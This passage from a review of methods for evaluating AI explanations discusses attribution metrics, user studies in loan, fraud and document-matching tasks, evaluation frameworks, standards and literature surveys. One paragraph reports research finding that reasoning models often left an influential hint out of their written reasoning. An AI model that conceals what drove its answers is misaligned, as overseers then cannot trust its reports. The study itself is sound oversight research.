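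An excellent metric would score about 0.88 overall rather than the maximum of 1, because one of the four measurements is an average p-value, which would be about 0.5 for a metric whose scores varied only by chance. The ranking results are more worrying than the overall scores. After a small amount of noise was added, faithfulness correlation gave an attribution method the same rank as before only 33% to 34% of the time, about what random rankings of the three methods tested would produce. Pixel-flipping gave the same rank 71% to 72% of the time. Faithfulness correlation draws its groups of features at random, so larger samples might make its rankings more consistent.

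Hedström and colleagues stress that consistency doesn't make a metric valid. A complexity metric based on entropy kept exactly the same ranking after every small change, but it doesn't measure anything about the model's reasoning.

Klein and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods on images, 3D scans and 3D shapes, which produced about 378,000 scores. For each method, they tested whether metrics for the same property ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. On images, the metrics did so in a large majority of cases for three methods, including KernelSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT.

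Random rankings would pass about 10% of the time at the threshold the researchers used, so 27% is above chance. The other 73% of cases don't prove disagreement, because each test involved at most 11 metrics and could easily miss moderate agreement. The result does show that a paper with one or two metrics could have reached a different conclusion with others. That may be why Klein and colleagues found contradictory verdicts on Grad-CAM among 18 earlier studies.

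They recommend running many metrics, ranking the methods on each, and reporting the average rank and the spread. Sarpong and Commey also advise using several metrics and reporting where the results disagree. Reporting disagreements is sensible, but an average can hide the most relevant result. In the loan example, a team that averaged the infidelity and stability ranks would rate A and B as tied. It would do better to choose the metric that matches the explanation's claim and use the others as warnings.

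### Quantus and OpenXAI

Quantus, a free software library from Hedström and colleagues, sorts its metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localization, randomization, complexity and axiomatic metrics. The faithfulness group includes pixel-flipping and faithfulness correlation. Robustness is another word for stability, and complexity covers sparsity. The other three groups automate checks described earlier. Localization metrics compare heat maps with outlines, randomization metrics scramble the model's weights, and axiomatic metrics test properties such as completeness. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several types of data, uses the same six groups to organize the metrics it found.

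OpenXAI is a benchmark from 2022 that includes two metrics based on small random changes. Shanklin and colleagues describe them in terms of the features that the explanation ranks highest:

- PGI (prediction gap on important features) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| when only the top k features change, where higher is better
- PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) = the same average when only the remaining features change, where lower is better

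Suppose k is 2 and the change adds 0.1 to each selected feature. A's top two are postcode and debt, so its PGI is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and its PGU is 0.1. B's top two are missed payments and debt, so its PGI and PGU are both 0.3. A scores better on both metrics. But for the applicant whose debt is 4, a correct list of contributions puts debt first and, with k = 1, gets a PGI of 0.2, while a list with postcode first would get 0.3. Small changes measure slopes, so these metrics can give a lower score to an explanation that reports contributions correctly.

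The libraries implement the formulas, but users still have to decide what replaces a removed feature, how many features to remove at a time, how large the random changes should be, and whether to keep the signs of the attributions. Software usually supplies default values, and users who accept them adopt a baseline and a claim to test without having considered either. Klein and colleagues had to set some of the metrics' parameters separately for each data set. Anyone reporting a score should include these settings, because changing one of them can reverse the result, as the loan example shows.

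### Metrics for written explanations

A language model's written explanation has no attributions to rank, so most of these metrics don't apply to it. A common alternative is to ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is the share of switched answers whose explanations mention it.

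Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint and examining the step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

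If an explanation doesn't mention the hint, that is good evidence against it, provided that the tester has repeated the original question to see how often the answer changes by itself. If it does mention the hint, that is weaker evidence in its favor, because the rest of the explanation could still be wrong. The test also doesn't measure every kind of faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that researchers have proposed several incompatible definitions of faithfulness for step-by-step reasoning, so scores from different tests may not be comparable.

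### Why only a third used a metric

The published survey results don't include people's reasons for not using a metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame a lack of proven relevance, and call such metrics "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". The unreliable results above are a good reason to be sceptical, but scepticism can't explain why people who don't know about a metric don't use it.

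The other obvious reason people may not use metrics is that they lack the knowledge or tools. Fifteen respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality. At most 12 of them can have used a metric, so between three and 15 were among the 22 people who did not. That leaves at least seven of the 22 who did not report this problem. Lack of knowledge could therefore explain most of the non-use, or very little of it, but probably not all of it.

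There is less evidence about tools. Four people said they could not find an easy ready-made implementation, and ten had trouble with computing resources or data, but both answers were about explanation methods, not metrics. Many people had chosen their explanation method for convenience, so convenience might matter for metrics too. Eight of the 34 had used explanations based on language models, for which there may have been no suitable metric.

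Moshkovitz and colleagues could narrow this down by counting, from the answers they already have, how many of the 15 people used a metric. The count wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who had tried three metrics and got three different rankings might also say that they did not know how to check quality, and that answer would support both accounts. Researchers could ask non-users for their reasons in a follow-up survey, but an experiment would be better. They could give some teams a metric already set up for their model and see whether the teams use it. If they did, the obstacle was probably a lack of knowledge or tools. If they ran it once and went back to asking an expert, the argument about relevance would look much stronger.

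## Testing whether explanations help people

Explanations can have a perfect faithfulness score without helping people make better decisions. To find out whether explanations help its loan officers, a bank would have to compare the quality of their decisions with and without them. Only 11.8% of the survey respondents had run a user study, and user studies often collect opinions instead of measuring performance.

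An easy way to test whether explanations help people is to ask them. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants rated statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" on a seven-point scale. But such ratings may reveal little about whether an explanation contains anything useful. Researchers can check this with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared survey responses from 32 people who had received placebos and 35 who had received explanations they could act on. The groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of satisfaction with the AI agent (p = 0.85) or of how much the explanations had helped (p = 0.21). A comparison of groups this small could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation, but people with usable explanations seemed, if anything, to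 rate them as less helpful than the other group rated the placebos.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose the bank wants to know whether explanations help its officers with difficult applications. It could give real loan officers past applications from borrowers whose repayment record it already knows, and randomly assign each application to one of four conditions:

1. The officer sees only the application.
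2. The officer also sees the model's risk score.
3. The officer sees the application, the score and Explanation A.
4. The officer sees the application, the score and a placebo.

The effect of the explanation is the difference between conditions 2 and 3. Comparing conditions 1 and 3 would attribute the score's effect to the explanation as well. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) points out this flaw in an earlier study of anaesthetists, which compared doctors working alone with doctors who had both predictions and explanations.

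The placebo shows whether the content of the explanation matters or only its presence. Explanation B would be a good placebo. A random list of features would also work, though officers may notice that it makes no sense.

Participants should resemble the eventual users in ways that affect how they read an explanation. Most explanations are charts or heat maps, yet *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) found that only one of 79 user evaluations reported including people with a visual impairment.

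Before collecting data, the bank should choose its main outcome, such as accuracy, time, or the money lost through bad decisions, because one of several outcomes may look good by chance. It should also record how often officers accept the model's correct recommendations and how often they reject its wrong ones. An explanation that leads officers to agree with the model every time could raise their accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors.

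*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested explanations for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Some participants did not understand what to do, and the researchers later wished they had written clearer instructions and added attention checks throughout the survey.

The number of decisions needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. For accuracy, a standard estimate for each condition is

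n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with the explanation. The two constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% takes about 900 decisions per condition, while an improvement from 65% to 80% takes only about 135. The formula treats decisions as independent. Decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other, so the bank would need more decisions than this, and preferably more officers.

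### Three studies of fraud detection

Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, have worked on three studies of this kind. The first two used purchases from an online retailer, where a model approves low-risk purchases, rejects high-risk ones, and sends uncertain ones to human analysts.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts the purchase details, then added the model's score, and then explanations from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Accuracy was 62.0% with the details alone, 51.0% with the score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with the explanations. The explanations seemed to restore some of the accuracy lost when the score was added, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

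The sample was artificial because the researchers had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, new purchases and the real fraud rate of 15%. They also let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The analysts saw 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions were controls, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant features such as the last two digits of an internet address.

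The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

revenue lost = 1 − realized revenue / possible revenue

Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, which included the risk of losing the customer. Approving a fraudulent one counted as a $300 loss. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the actual analysts were in any condition.

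| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per purchase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

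No explanation method reduced losses compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The random features did about as well as the real explanations, yet the analysts felt more confident with the real ones. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With LIME, the analysts were the most confident and the most accurate but also had the largest losses, although the difference in losses could be due to chance.

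The analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone when they saw the random and irrelevant features. These came last, so practice probably doesn't explain the earlier rise in confidence. The analysts could apparently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this did not improve their decisions.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not rule out a modest benefit from explanations. Its 90% ranges extend roughly two to three percentage points either side of the revenue losses for the real explanations and for the score alone. The researchers chose the cost weights after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts. If a missed fraud had cost only the value of the purchase, and all purchases were worth the same, LIME would probably have done slightly better than the score alone. This is a good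 reason to fix the weights before the experiment.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a larger study in which 37 participants, including professional analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets. They compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what replaces a missing feature, with giving no explanation. The odds ratios for accuracy, where 1 means no effect, ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none was clearly different from 1. The highest, 1.19, has a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.7. For someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that range corresponds to an accuracy of between 77% and 87%, so this study could also have missed a useful improvement.

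The odds ratios for confidence were all above 1, with a maximum of 1.58, but only about half were clearly above 1. The paper's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore slightly too strong. Still, two studies have found greater confidence without a detectable improvement in decisions, which is a risk for any company whose analysts check less carefully when they feel sure.

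### When explanations made people worse

An explanation can also do measurable harm. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how conference organizers match submitted papers to suitable reviewers. As a stand-in for that task, they asked 271 people recruited online to match a short summary to one of three news articles, each shown with a model's similarity score. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used a pilot study to choose the sample size.

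Each person answered four easy questions and twelve hard ones. In the hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time, no better than guessing.

| Help with the hard questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores only | 46.6% |
| Scores and SHAP highlights | 35.2% |
| Scores and an automatic summary's key sentences | 36.7% |
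| Scores and passages similar to the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP's highlights may have been perfectly faithful in showing which words affected the model's score, but the score was useless on these questions. The most successful highlights directed people to the passages they needed to compare, without explaining the model.

Most participants in every group with highlights called them helpful, including those who did worse because of them. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), an overview of this work, describes the participants as more confident, but they were asked about helpfulness, which is a slightly different question. The experiment doesn't show that SHAP would mislead experts who assign reviewers, since they know the field and the model might do better on their papers.

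### Predicting the model is a different job

Many researchers use a simpler task, in which people predict the model's answer from an input and an explanation. This tests whether people can follow the explanation, but few users need to do this. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with a real decision.

In one experiment, people saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answer. Another group judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

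| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy with similar meals when the AI made errors | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredient lists when the AI made errors | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. When they made real decisions, they preferred the ingredient lists, even though the similar meals made them better at catching the AI's mistakes. The researchers suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can skip one that takes effort when they make their own decision.

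Although the prediction task was misleading in other ways, its participants preferred the similar meals, which turned out to be better for catching errors. A team that relied on preferences would have chosen better by using this artificial task, but only by luck, because accuracy on the task was the same for both kinds of explanation.

Overall, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only recommendations and 46% for those without the AI. Always following the AI would have given 75%. These results are some evidence that explanations can help, but the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when they came from only 84 people, just 19 of whom were in the group without explanations.

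A simplified task can be more informative if it keeps the part of the job that matters. Liao, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that if users need to know when to distrust a model, researchers could ask them to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

### Explanations written in sentences

A language model's explanation can be convincing without being faithful, so Moshkovitz and colleagues think it is especially important to test whether the explanation helps people do a task better, rather than whether people find it plausible or satisfying.

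The loan design also works here, and a placebo is easy to make. One group sees only the model's answer, a second also sees the model's explanation, and a third sees the answer with a placebo, which is an argument that researchers told another language model to write in defense of the answer. If the second and third groups accept equally many wrong answers, the model's explanation is no better than the placebo at helping people catch errors.

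Automatic text scores are a poor substitute for testing explanations with people, at least on older evidence. *e-ViL* (2021) compared such scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images, and the highest correlation was 0.293. Even a much higher correlation would only have shown that the scores predict people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it helps them.

### Why projects skip these studies

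The cost depends heavily on who takes part. Buçinca and colleagues paid their online participants a total of $965 for the two main experiments. The seven conditions in the second fraud study took about 45 hours of reviewing, judging by the published times. That isn't much for a company, but the study already used all three analysts available for that work, who had to fit it around their regular jobs, and more money would not have added another with the same experience.

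Mistakes in user studies are also hard to correct. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, note that changing a user study usually means running it again, whereas researchers can easily calculate another metric later. A team that builds models may have no one who knows how to design an experiment with people, so Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest working with specialists in human-computer interaction.

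A simpler test is enough for some questions. If the bank only wants to know whether an explanation is faithful, it should test the model. If it already knows that Explanation B ignores the model, it has no reason to test B with officers except as a placebo. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) consider simplified tasks suitable for general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand best under time pressure.

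Researchers can also screen explanations with simulated users, an approach proposed in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). They train a model to do the user's task from the information the user would see. If adding an explanation doesn't improve the model's accuracy, the explanation probably contains little extra information for the task.

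Martin and colleagues tried this on the fraud data, training on 1,000 purchases and testing on 500. The simulated analysts did not do significantly better with explanations, and neither did the real analysts. This agreement is weak support for the method, because a simulation that could never detect a benefit would have given the same result. The simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the original fraud score did. Simulated users also can't show whether an explanation saves a tired person time by pointing to the right line on a screen.

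### Metrics that predict performance

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise they call task-grounded objective evaluation. A team may use an automatic score in place of a user study, but only after showing that the score predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, before the bank could count sparsity as a merit, it would have to test the hypothesis that officers decide better with shorter explanations.

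To validate infidelity for its loan officers, the bank could proceed as follows:

1. Collect many kinds of explanation, including some that it has deliberately made worse, so that their infidelity varies widely.
2. Measure how much each kind improves officers' decisions compared with the score alone.
3. Check whether explanations with lower infidelity bring larger improvements.
4. Use the result to predict the improvement from a new kind of explanation, and test the prediction with different officers.

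The comparison in step 2 should use applications of equal difficulty. Otherwise, infidelity might be low on simple applications that officers would have judged correctly anyway. The bank also needs many kinds of explanation. With only eight, the rank correlation between infidelity and improvement would need a magnitude of about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether common metrics, including sparsity and a version of the deletion metric, predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. None of the metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The researchers conclude that the metrics are also unrelated to usefulness in decisions, but they did not report testing whether the metrics predicted accuracy. The metrics would have had little to predict,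 since no version of SHAP clearly changed accuracy.

A team can validate a metric only on a task where some explanations help more than others. Document matching is a better candidate than fraud detection because highlights changed accuracy in document matching by −11 to +12 percentage points, depending on the method. One possible metric is the share of the decisive passages that the highlights cover. In an example from Kim and colleagues about a volcanic eruption, only one article mentioned rising river levels. The more successful method highlighted that detail, but SHAP did not visibly do so. This metric could predict which highlights help people choose the right article, but it would not measure faithfulness, because the decisive passage is the same regardless of which passages the model relies on.

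## Proposed frameworks and how to plan an evaluation

When a bank validates a metric on its own loan officers, it gets evidence about only one task. A second bank with a different model would have to validate the metric again or follow a general procedure for evaluating explanations. Researchers have proposed many such procedures, but none has become standard. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a review by Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Many were synonyms or overlapped.

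### Three levels of evaluation

The best-known framework comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper, which sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real job. Loan officers decide on applications with and without explanations.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Online participants might say which of two applicants the model would score higher.
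- A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Software calculates a score, such as the deletion metric.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) summarizes when each level is appropriate. Simplified tasks are useful when experts are scarce or expensive. Calculated scores suit methods that are not ready for users, or situations where a user study would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores worked best once user studies had shown that people could interpret the class of model being evaluated.

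The levels run from cheap and artificial to expensive and realistic. The more realistic levels give stronger evidence about usefulness, but not about faithfulness. An experiment with real loan officers might never reveal that Explanation B ignores the model, whereas resetting the postcode reveals it in one step. Nauta and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what people expect over more faithful ones.

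### Twelve properties

The levels do not specify which qualities of an explanation to test. Nauta and colleagues collected the qualities that earlier writers had asked for and merged them into twelve, whose names all begin with "co". The last column applies these twelve to the two loan explanations.

| Property | What it means | Explanations A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | A is correct and B is not |
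| Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour | B leaves out the postcode |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Both pass |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Both pass |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" or "what if?" | B's forecasts are wrong for three features |
| Covariate complexity | Its features make sense to people | Equal |
| Compactness | It is short | Equal |
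| Composition | Its format and organization are clear | Equal |
| Confidence | It includes a measure of certainty | Neither does |
| Context | It suits the user's needs | Depends on the reader |
| Coherence | It fits prior knowledge and beliefs | B fits loan officers' beliefs better |
| Controllability | The user can correct or adjust it | Neither allows this |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Listing the two separately helps stop a team from presenting one as the other. Nauta and colleagues also sort 29 kinds of automated test under the twelve headings, so the list works as an index. For example, they put agreement between explanation methods under coherence rather than correctness.

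The list does not rank the properties. A is better than B on three of them, B is better on one, and the other eight don't distinguish between them. A team could therefore report five or six properties on which B does as well as A. Nauta and colleagues recommend covering as many properties as possible, which makes selective reporting harder, but readers of a long report can still miss the one failure that matters, such as a false reason in a refusal letter, which no amount of compactness makes up for.

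The word "completeness" also has different meanings in different papers. Here it means covering the model's behaviour, but many attribution papers use it for the adding-up check, which B passes. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use. In their example, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but does not help with the diagnosis or the next step.

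### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who write and review research papers. It has five questions:

1. Do the researchers define precisely what they want to explain, for whom and for what use? A circular goal doesn't count.
2. Could an experiment refute their main claim?
3. Do they test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated goal? A convincing picture is not a test.
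4. Do they describe a concrete use? "Helps trust" is too vague.
5. Do they test the explanation with people in the intended setting, or at least with a metric that somebody has validated for the task?

Suppose a company sells the routine behind Explanation B with the promise that it helps officers trust the model. That promise fails the first, second and fourth questions before anyone runs an experiment. If the company instead states that each number is the feature's contribution to the score, the claim is precise enough to test, and resetting the postcode shows that it is false. The checklist is useful mainly because it helps people make precise, testable claims.

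It has no pass marks, and meeting all five points is demanding. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite papers that satisfy each point separately, but concede that perhaps no single paper satisfies all of them. Their example of a good definition comes from research on counterfactual explanations, where "the smallest feasible change that flips the decision" indicates what to measure. As a bad example, they give research that extracts "human-understandable concepts" from a model without defining what a concept is.

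### What the Dagstuhl seminar proposed

The 20 participants at the 2025 seminar came from computer science, human-computer interaction and related fields, and wanted to produce experimental designs that others could reuse. They started from a list of criteria by Liao and colleagues, and found that it concentrated on technical qualities and left out others, such as mental effort and how well people and AI perform as a team.

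Stumpf and colleagues mainly recommend choosing criteria according to how the explanations will be used. For an audit, they list fidelity, stability, the auditor's actual understanding, the auditor's trust, and coverage, which means explaining enough cases to represent the whole system. They consider team performance irrelevant to an audit but central to improving a model. In that case, the experiment has to compare experts who see explanations while correcting the model with experts who correct it without them, because the model might have improved anyway. They also put technical checks first, because there is little point in asking users about an explanation that misdescribes the model.

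In the most complete design, each nurse decides which of several patients gets the only free intensive-care bed. The nurse first chooses without help, then sees the AI's ranking, which is right 80% of the time, and chooses again. Some nurses see only the ranking, and others also see one of two kinds of explanation. Comparing the two choices shows how often nurses follow wrong advice and how often they ignore good advice, which overall accuracy would not show.

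The design for evaluating a hiring system is weaker because it would show which display makes the system seem fair, but not whether the explanations help people detect unfairness. Participants acting as applicants, managers and watchdogs would look at different displays and complete a questionnaire about how well the system does its job. To test whether they can detect unfairness, the researchers would need to include a system they know to be unfair. The report presents all of these designs as suggestions and leaves some details open, such as the number of decisions.

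### Standards and legal duties

The international standards organizations ISO and IEC published a joint technical specification, TS 6254, in September 2025. It describes methods for making AI systems explainable and advises on where they apply (ISO/IEC, 2025). About two pages cover the evaluation of a system's "explainability component", compared with about 25 for the catalogue of explanation methods.

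The engineering association IEEE approved a guide to explainable AI in 2024 whose scope includes performance evaluation. In November 2025, it approved a project to develop a stricter document, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which was still in development in mid-2026. The standard is meant to define the requirements a system must meet to be called partially or fully explainable. Buyers could demand that suppliers meet these requirements, but a label for a whole system would not show that a particular explanation is correct.

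The European Union's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output appropriately, and that human oversight guard against undue reliance on it. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, note that the Act offers no technical guidance on how to achieve this with explanations. They interviewed eight European experts in law, compliance and technology, several of whom complained that nobody could tell what counted as compliance. One expected companies to adopt "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". Explanation B would be a good example, since it is easy to produce and read but wrong.

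Only eight of the 50 people Dhaini and colleagues contacted agreed to an interview, so the study can't show how common this worry is. Some of the eight wanted rules tailored to each sector. The American rules on loan refusals are already specific to lending. They require accurate reasons, which in effect means faithful explanations, but lenders still have to decide how to test for faithfulness.

### What research papers do

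Papers that introduce explanation methods have not established a routine for evaluating them. Nauta and colleagues read 312 such papers from twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable, and they warn that authors may have picked those examples for that reason. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% of the papers, and a user study in 22%. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the field, or about 5% of all the papers.

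The share of papers that gave only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, and the share that reported quantitative results rose slightly. But 73 papers measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, so a paper can count as quantitatively evaluated when it has measured only whether its explanations match expectations.

The 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified with a language model are more recent, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method, 11% as including a user study, and 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. It answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, but only 25 answers were checked by hand, little more than one per question. The 88% agreement on those answers is therefore weak evidence for the accuracy of any single percentage. The model also recorded only what the papers claimed,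 so the 56% it counted as testing faithfulness may include papers whose tests were poor.

A third count is far lower. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large publication database, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and identified 128 that included a human study.

| Survey | Papers counted | Share with a human evaluation |
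|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from twelve conferences | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainable AI, from three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

Most of the gap between 0.7% and the other figures comes from how Suh and colleagues searched for studies. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and read only the 253 papers that matched. This search would have missed papers that describe their experiment only in the main text. It would also have missed abstracts that use only the phrase "user study", the usual name for this kind of experiment, because "study" was not among the search terms. Of the 237 matching papers that were on topic, 54% had a human study.

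The 0.7% figure is therefore a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%. But if the 11% from the machine-learning conferences held for all 18,254 papers, there would be about 2,000 human studies, and the search would have missed 14 out of every 15. That is possible given the missing search term, but the true share could also be lower than 11%, because the database covers many more kinds of paper than three selective conferences do.

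The difference between 22% and 11% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer, because the two reviews covered different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues included conferences on language, vision and web search, and counted only papers that introduced a method. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to a language conference and a vision conference from 2025, they found user studies in about 19% of papers at each. Judging from the published percentages, these two figures appear to be based on only about 56 and 26 papers. The subject matter has also changed. Almost a fifth of the 617 papers were mainly about the internal workings of models, and many of those may not have been written with a user in mind.

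In all three surveys, most papers did not test explanations on people, and even the number of human studies overstates the useful evidence. Thirteen of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues found did not report how many people took part. Some studies only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

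### Why no framework has won

One reason is that people disagree about what an explanation is. Nauta and colleagues define it as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. At Dagstuhl, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined it as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. A draft of the ISO/IEC technical specification allows both. It counts as an explanation any "justification" that is sufficient for the decision, whether or not it influenced the system.

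These definitions lead to different tests. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but their missed payments would have justified a refusal on their own. A letter that cites the missed payments is a false explanation under the first definition but could be a good one under Clark's. Experiments can't establish which definition is right, although the law on refusal letters determines which one applies to those letters.

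The disagreement also affects people who build products. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write requirements for explanations of a driver-assistance feature. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and they struggled to write testable requirements. When they reviewed the results, they often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help the user. The study is small and its findings are preliminary, but they show how a vague definition leaves a team with nothing to test its explanations against.

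Differences in purpose partly explain why there is no single test for everything. An auditor needs broad coverage of cases, while a nurse needs help with one decision. But people with the same purpose haven't settled on a test either. Lenders who write refusal letters have much the same task, yet the official guidance gives them two methods that can produce different reasons.

The lack of ground truth probably matters more, at least for faithfulness. When two metrics rank explanations differently, researchers usually have no correct answer to check them against, so both stay in use. Usefulness is easier to score because many decisions have a known outcome, though outcome data can be incomplete. Stumpf and colleagues note that a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

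Academic rewards for new methods may add to the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in itself. The 77% share of papers that propose methods fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody has counted the evaluation papers that reviewers rejected. Other areas of machine learning reward new methods just as much but have still agreed on how to measure accuracy, because their test data come with correct answers. Rewards for novelty probably do the most harm where no result can show that a new method is worse than an old one.

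### Foundations first, or practice first

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should prioritize definitions, testable claims and evaluation over developing more methods. They do not want work on methods to stop, and they exempt research that studies the inside of models for its own sake.

Moshkovitz and colleagues use "foundations" to mean clear goals and tests that any future method would have to meet, not theorems about existing methods. This is their answer to critics who might argue that the field is too young for foundations. If many current methods are broken, those critics could say, a theory built around them would be wasted, and it would be better to try something new. The answer is a good one, because people need a test before they can tell which methods are broken.

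Others might prefer quick results, since a developer with a faulty model this week can't wait years for a definition, and most survey respondents reported that explanations had helped them. The researchers reply that neglecting foundations is short-sighted and that principles will bring larger gains in the long run. That may be true, but they offer no evidence for this prediction. The developer's need is also compatible with the researchers' programme, because checking one explanation against one model takes minutes and requires no general theory.

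The most serious objection is that standards could emerge from practice, as theory did in deep learning after engineers found what worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that rising accuracy on shared tests clearly showed progress in deep learning, but explanation research has no such signal, so more methods would add to the confusion.

The reply is convincing for faithfulness on real models but less so for usefulness. The document-matching experiment by Kim and colleagues clearly showed which highlights helped people, so researchers could improve highlights for that task without first agreeing on what an explanation is. There is also reason for caution about foundations, because Doshi-Velez and Kim called for rigour in 2017 and the many lists of desirable properties since then have not produced agreement. Another definition will help only if people use it to reject explanations that fail.

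### One benchmark or many tests

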